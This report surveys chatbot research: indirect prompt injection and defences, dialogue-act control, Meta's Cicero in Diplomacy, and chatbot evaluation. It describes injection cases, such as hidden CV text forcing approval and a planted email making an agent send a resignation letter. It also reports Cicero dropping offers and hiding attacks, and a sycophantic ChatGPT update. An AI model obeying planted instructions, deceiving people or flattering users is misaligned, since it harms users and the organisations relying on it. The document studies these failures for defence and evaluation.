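Ratings affect a chatbot only after its developers retrain it, but a document the chatbot fetches can affect it immediately. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document all reach the LLM as one sequence of tokens. The model has learned to follow instructions in its input, and nothing in its design forces it to treat any part of that input only as material to read.

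In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the CV, and the system may do so. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the system and only writes something that it will later read.

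Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because the model has no separate categories for instructions and data, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark a passage as data and train the model to treat it that way, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

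Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the problem. Until then, researchers had mostly worried about people who tried to make a chatbot break its own rules. With indirect injection, the person using the chatbot can be the victim. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes:

- Information gathering: the chatbot draws private details out of the user or passes on data it can reach.
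- Fraud: it directs the user to a scam, with the authority of a trusted assistant.
- Intrusion: the attacker gains lasting control of the model or a way into connected systems.
- Malware: the chatbot spreads harmful links, or passes the planted instructions on to other chatbots.
- Manipulated content: it gives false summaries, hides sources or slips in undisclosed advertising.
- Loss of availability: it becomes slow, or stops giving useful answers.

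They demonstrated several of these on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers prepared pages on their own computers that made it misreport search results, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and press the user for their real name. The effect usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat also blocked some instructions when a user typed them but accepted them from a page. In mock applications built on OpenAI's models, planted instructions spread from one email assistant to another. They also returned after an assistant was reset, because it had saved them in its memory.

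These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible and easy to write, but not how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, explaining that these are hard to measure in a conversation that depends on the user's replies. They did note that their attacks often worked on the first attempt, although those on a code-writing assistant became much less effective inside larger programs.

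### Agents that act

Most chatbots of early 2023, if hijacked, could do little more than give the user a bad answer. A hijacked AI agent can do more harm because it is an LLM connected to tools and works through a task in many steps with little supervision. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, clicks and types in the user's browser, so a successful attack could lead it to send emails, move money or delete files.

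OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a test in which a user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI had found this weakness with an LLM trained to invent attacks, try them on a simulated agent and improve them. The company then trained the real agent to resist the attacks the LLM discovered. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents.

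### Can developers remove the weakness?

Laboratories have made attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in a web browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each task. The attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming text for planted instructions. Anthropic called the remaining risk meaningful and wrote that "no browser agent is immune".

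The figures improved again in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. This is a strong result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, and real attackers look for whatever the tests missed. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

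OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'". In the same month, David C wrote that it might never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be, and warned against products that claim to stop it. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, had made the same judgement.

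If developers cannot remove the weakness, they can limit the damage. David C recommends ordinary software controls that restrict what the system can do, whatever the LLM writes. One simple rule is that when an LLM reads a text, its permissions should drop to those of the text's author. An assistant reading email from a stranger would then have no access to tools that the stranger shouldn't control. The rule makes the assistant less useful, since people want it to act on their messages.

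The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent did the work.

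CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced this guidance on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, repeats the advice. Anthropic says it aims for a future in which agents can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from prompt injection. Following the agencies' advice would mean not giving agents such tasks for now.

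## How should a chatbot's conversation be controlled and judged?

Restricting a chatbot's permissions limits what it can do, but developers also want some control over what it writes in each turn. Marilyn Walker and Emily Dinan both presented systems in which a separate component decides what a message should achieve and an LLM writes it. João Sedoc spoke about how to judge the quality of the resulting conversation.

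### Choosing what an utterance should do

A dialogue act is something a speaker does by talking, such as asking, informing, agreeing, recommending, or confirming what they have heard. Walker (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Dialogue Management using Prompt-Based Transfer Learning*, argued that a social chatbot needs the whole range of these acts to hold a user's interest. Walker's group wanted to control the dialogue acts of Athena, its entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition.

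A chatbot can use the same facts for different purposes. Suppose it knows that Sledgehammer Games made *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*, that the game is for mature players and that its ratings are excellent. It can state these facts, give an opinion of the game, or recommend it to someone who likes that studio. If a user asked for a recommendation, a reply that only lists the facts is a poor one, even though they are all true.

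Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*, describe the method behind the talk. They put up to ten examples of the required act in the prompt, have the LLM write many candidate replies, and then rank them. If d is the required act, a the facts and y a candidate, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | d, a) ∝ p(d | y, a) × p(a | y) × p(y)

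The first term on the right is the probability that the candidate performs the required act, which a trained classifier estimates. The second is how accurately the candidate expresses the facts, which a script checks by counting missing or wrong ones. The third is how natural the candidate sounds, which Ramirez and colleagues measured by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns to the sentence.

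Multiplying the terms lets a very fluent sentence make up for a missing fact. The best-performing ranking applied the tests in order instead. It kept the candidates that performed the right act, then those with the most accurate facts, then those whose words best matched the list of facts (to remove invented content), and finally chose the most fluent.

The main test had 360 items about video games, 40 for each of nine acts.

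| Method | Right act | Facts accurate | Both perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 900 examples | 80.6% | 97.7% | 78.6% |
| Jurassic-1 (175 billion parameters), 10 examples in the prompt | 100% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-3, 10 examples and a definition of the act | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), 10 examples and a definition | 81.9% | 78.3% | 35.6% |

Ranking raised the share of replies with the right dialogue act from 62 to 91 per cent, averaged over the experiments on video games.

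The perfect scores need some caution because the classifier that helped choose the replies also marked them. Two experts therefore checked 100 of ChatGPT's replies by hand and found no wrong acts, wrong facts or hallucinations, though a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. Jurassic-1 did worse, with annotators finding 14 to 40 hallucinations in each set of 360 replies under the five rankings with published counts.

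The experiments also gave the system the dialogue act and the facts in advance. They show that an LLM can recommend a game when told to, but not that a chatbot can work out when a recommendation is welcome. Ramirez and colleagues noted that generating many candidate responses may be too slow for live conversation, and that someone could use good control over recommendations to sell things.

### Cicero: messages tied to a plan

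Dinan's talk covered Cicero, a system from Meta that chooses its own aims. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and a player who needs allies may also need to betray them.

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on messages from 40,408 online games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that a planning component first gives the model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

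To teach the model this connection, the team had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. The moves players later made were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. The team therefore trained another model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to predict, for each message, what both players would have done if the conversation had stopped there. On a small test set, these labels matched the messages' content 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

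The planner has to predict what the other players will do, including those who may be lying. It assumes that each player i chooses a strategy π_i that maximises

U_i = u_i − λ × D(π_i, τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score. The strategy τ_i is what people usually do in such a position after such a conversation, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π_i departs from it. When λ is large, the planner predicts that players will behave as the conversation suggests, and when λ is small, it predicts that they will do whatever raises their expected score. A promise from another player therefore changes Cicero's prediction but doesn't determine it, and has less effect when that player would score more by breaking the promise.

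Several filters then check each message. One group of classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter looks for messages that contradict the plan, and a third rejects those likely to lower Cicero's score, for example by telling an enemy where it will attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a machine. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for the people it played. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

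### Was Cicero honest, and did it cooperate?

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, and tried to achieve this by basing its messages on the moves it planned to make. But Cicero made a new plan after every message it sent or received, so it could make a sincere offer and drop it minutes later. It could also stay silent about an attack, and the filter that removed messages likely to hurt its position made this more likely. The team admitted that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans outright.

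Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, including workshop co-organiser Jonathan May, tested Cicero's conduct directly in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). In 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that machines were taking part. The players recorded their planned moves before each negotiation and marked every message they thought was a lie, including their own. A program extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the moves.

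Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. By the program's count, it broke a commitment to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other. Yet the players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages between humans.

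This mostly supports the claim of honesty, but the measurement is rough. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a false promise of alliance that named no particular move.

When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, it succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when people made such suggestions to each other. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, letting some copies exchange meaningful messages instead of random ones gained them at most about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), too little to distinguish from zero. Playing as France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. Part of the reason, as Bakhtin and colleagues had already acknowledged, is that Cicero considered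 how its messages would affect the current turn but not how they would affect a relationship over the whole game.

### Measuring more than coherence

Cicero's victories were weak evidence of how well it conversed, and coherence is a similarly limited measure of ordinary chatbots. Sedoc argued that once chatbots match or surpass people on coherence, evaluators should turn to qualities such as empathy, emotion and the traits of users. Some evidence suggested that the existing measures were becoming less useful. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) compared automatic metrics on 1,750 chatbots and found that the metrics' correlations were lower among the best chatbots than across the full set.

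Giorgi, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Metrics for Dialog System Evaluation*, with Sedoc among them, proposed five additions:

- Emotional entropy: how evenly the words of a message are spread over eight basic emotions, such as joy, fear and trust. A message that expresses only one of them scores 0.
- Emotion matching: how closely the ranking of those emotions in the chatbot's reply follows the ranking in the user's message.
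- Language style matching: how similar the two sides are in their use of small words such as pronouns, articles and negations.
- Agreeableness: a personality score that a statistical model predicts from the chatbot's words.
- Empathy: a similar prediction of how the writer would score on a questionnaire about concern for others.

They tested the metrics on 21 conversations each with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot, and on older public datasets. On one large collection of replies, the best existing metric explained 18.8 per cent of the variation in people's judgements of whether a reply was appropriate. Adding the first three psychological metrics raised this to 31.5 per cent. On the newer conversations the gain was small, from 13.3 to 14.4 per cent.

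Giorgi and colleagues also found that BlenderBot scored high on both empathy and agreeableness, and concluded that ChatGPT "lacks empathy and personality". That conclusion is stronger than the data can support. The model that scored empathy was trained on Facebook posts, and even for people its predictions had a correlation of only 0.26 with questionnaire scores. A low score shows that ChatGPT's wording differs from that of Facebook users who describe themselves as caring. In addition, five members of the laboratory held all the conversations.

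### Getting more from each human rating

Metrics like these still need human judgements to check them against, and human judgements cost money. The other half of Sedoc's talk was about item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Its two-parameter form is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a student answers an item correctly, and θ is the student's ability. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is one half. The discrimination, a, is how steeply P rises around b.

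A student whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty (θ − b = 1) has a 0.73 chance of success if a = 1 and a 0.88 chance if a = 2. For a student one unit below the difficulty, the chances are 0.27 and 0.12. The item with a = 2 separates these two students better, so an examiner needs fewer answers to tell them apart. Statisticians measure this as information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. At θ = b, the information is 0.25 for the first item and 1 for the second, so one item with a = 2 gives as much information as four with a = 1.

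The sharper item has the advantage only for students whose ability is close to its difficulty. For a student three units above that difficulty, it provides less information than the other item (0.010 against 0.045), because such a student almost never gets it wrong.

Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, treated each prompt as an exam question and each pair of chatbots as a student, with θ as the difference in quality between the two. Three people compared the chatbots' replies to a prompt and chose the better one or called a tie. Wins minus losses gave a score from −3 to 3. Because this is a scale and not simply right or wrong, Sedoc and Ungar used a graded version of IRT, which applies the same curve to the chance of reaching each score c:

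P(score ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_jc)))

Each prompt j has one discrimination, a_j, and a separate difficulty, b_jc, for each score.

Sedoc and Ungar started with 200 prompts and 20 comparisons between chatbots. For each comparison, they used the other 19 to find the prompts that best distinguished between chatbots. The best 100 gave estimates as precise as all 200, while 100 random prompts were clearly worse. According to the *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020), a full comparison took 600 ratings and cost $7.20, so the saving is modest for one comparison but adds up for a team that tests every new version. On another dataset, Sedoc and Ungar could cut 1,000 prompts to 150 with little loss.

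The prompt "My name is david. What is my name?" helped distinguish among the weaker chatbots of 2020, but comparing stronger ones required a prompt like "What is the purpose of being intelligent?" A fixed test therefore becomes less useful as chatbots improve, and item response theory (IRT) shows which prompts to retire. IRT selects prompts that produce clear preferences, but it cannot show whether the raters were judging the right thing.

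### Does seeming empathetic help the user?

A chatbot can sound caring and still do harm. Giorgi and colleagues warned that a chatbot that is agreeable or matches its user's style will reinforce toxic messages by going along with them. A 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic showed a related danger, because users liked replies that fed their anger and doubts.

Recent measures of empathy do little to exclude this. One prompt in *EthicMind* (2026) has an evaluator score each reply for empathy from 1 to 10 and ignore its ethical content, so a warm reply that encourages a bad decision could score highly. A framework can score ethics separately, but then someone has to decide how to weigh the two scores. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of chatbots for emotional support, lists measures such as warmth, the emotion a reply produces and whether the chatbot made the user feel better.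 Flattery could score well on all of these, and none of them measures whether the user is better off a month later.

Even perceived empathy is hard to measure automatically. In *ER-EDF* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, people chose the more empathetic of two replies. Three automatic metrics agreed with their choices in 68.5 to 75.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

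### Chatbots as moderators

Hyundong Cho and May looked at effects on behaviour in a poster proposing LLMs as moderators that talk to people who are being abusive online, instead of deleting their comments or banning them. Cho, Liu and colleagues published a fuller study, *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, in November 2023.

The researchers took 20 heated threads from Reddit and asked paid participants to play the user who had made the offending comment. Each participant exchanged three turns with a moderator, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. Participants then rated from 0 to 4 how fair and specific the moderator had been, and how far it had made them more cooperative and respectful. The study compared five chatbots and collected about 36 ratings for each. Two were existing models for encouraging good behaviour, and three were versions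 of GPT-4 with different prompts.

The best moderator was a version of GPT-4 that used Socratic questions, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy that gets people to examine their own beliefs. It scored significantly higher than all the others for fairness and for specific feedback. Its lead was less clear for cooperation and respect, and Cho and colleagues concluded that the moderators struggled to change how people behaved. Outside observers who rated the conversations gave the GPT-4 moderators similar marks to the participants' for fairness, but significantly lower ones for making the user cooperative and respectful. Participants may have overestimated how much they had changed. They were also acting a part, and a person who is really angry may be harder to influence.

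Two other papers accepted by the workshop dealt with conduct. Xiao Ma and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals, questions about what would follow if the facts were different, to improve a model's moral reasoning. Ezgi Korkmaz proposed a way to expose biases in LLMs through "reward based questioning".

### How evaluation works in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often have an LLM do the rating. As is typical, the *EthicMind* prompt gives the judge a scoring guide and asks for a short justification. It also specifies that polite acknowledgement alone does not deserve a 7, presumably because judges are otherwise too generous. LLM judges have other known biases, such as preferring longer answers and whichever answer they read first.

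The usual check on such a judge is to compare its scores with people's. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a public competition that made this comparison for automatic metrics, on up to ten qualities of a conversation. The data included the three-chatbot conversations from 2023 and newer ones with systems such as Claude and Gemini. The final test used only 120 conversations, a small sample for distinguishing between good metrics on so many qualities.

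Public preference rankings collect votes from people who compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. A statistical model, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, estimates each chatbot's strength from the wins and losses. Unlike IRT, it does not estimate the difficulty of each question, so an easy question counts as much as a revealing one. A single ranking can also hide conflicts between pairwise results. In Sedoc and Ungar's data, chatbot A beat chatbot B and did somewhat worse than chatbot C, yet raters found B and C equally good. Voters, like the users who rated ChatGPT, may also favor answers that please them over answers that are correct.

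Simulated users are LLMs that play the person in the conversation, so a developer can run thousands of tests overnight. In 2023, Cho and colleagues used a simple version in which one LLM played both the moderator and the angry Reddit user, and they revised the moderator's prompt until the conversations looked right. A simulated user may be easier to persuade than a real one, so a moderator that succeeds with it may fail with people.

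All three methods therefore still need some human judgements as a check. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) uses IRT to choose which outputs people should rate. Its formula adds an upper limit on the chance of success, because even the best system can fail on an ambiguous item.
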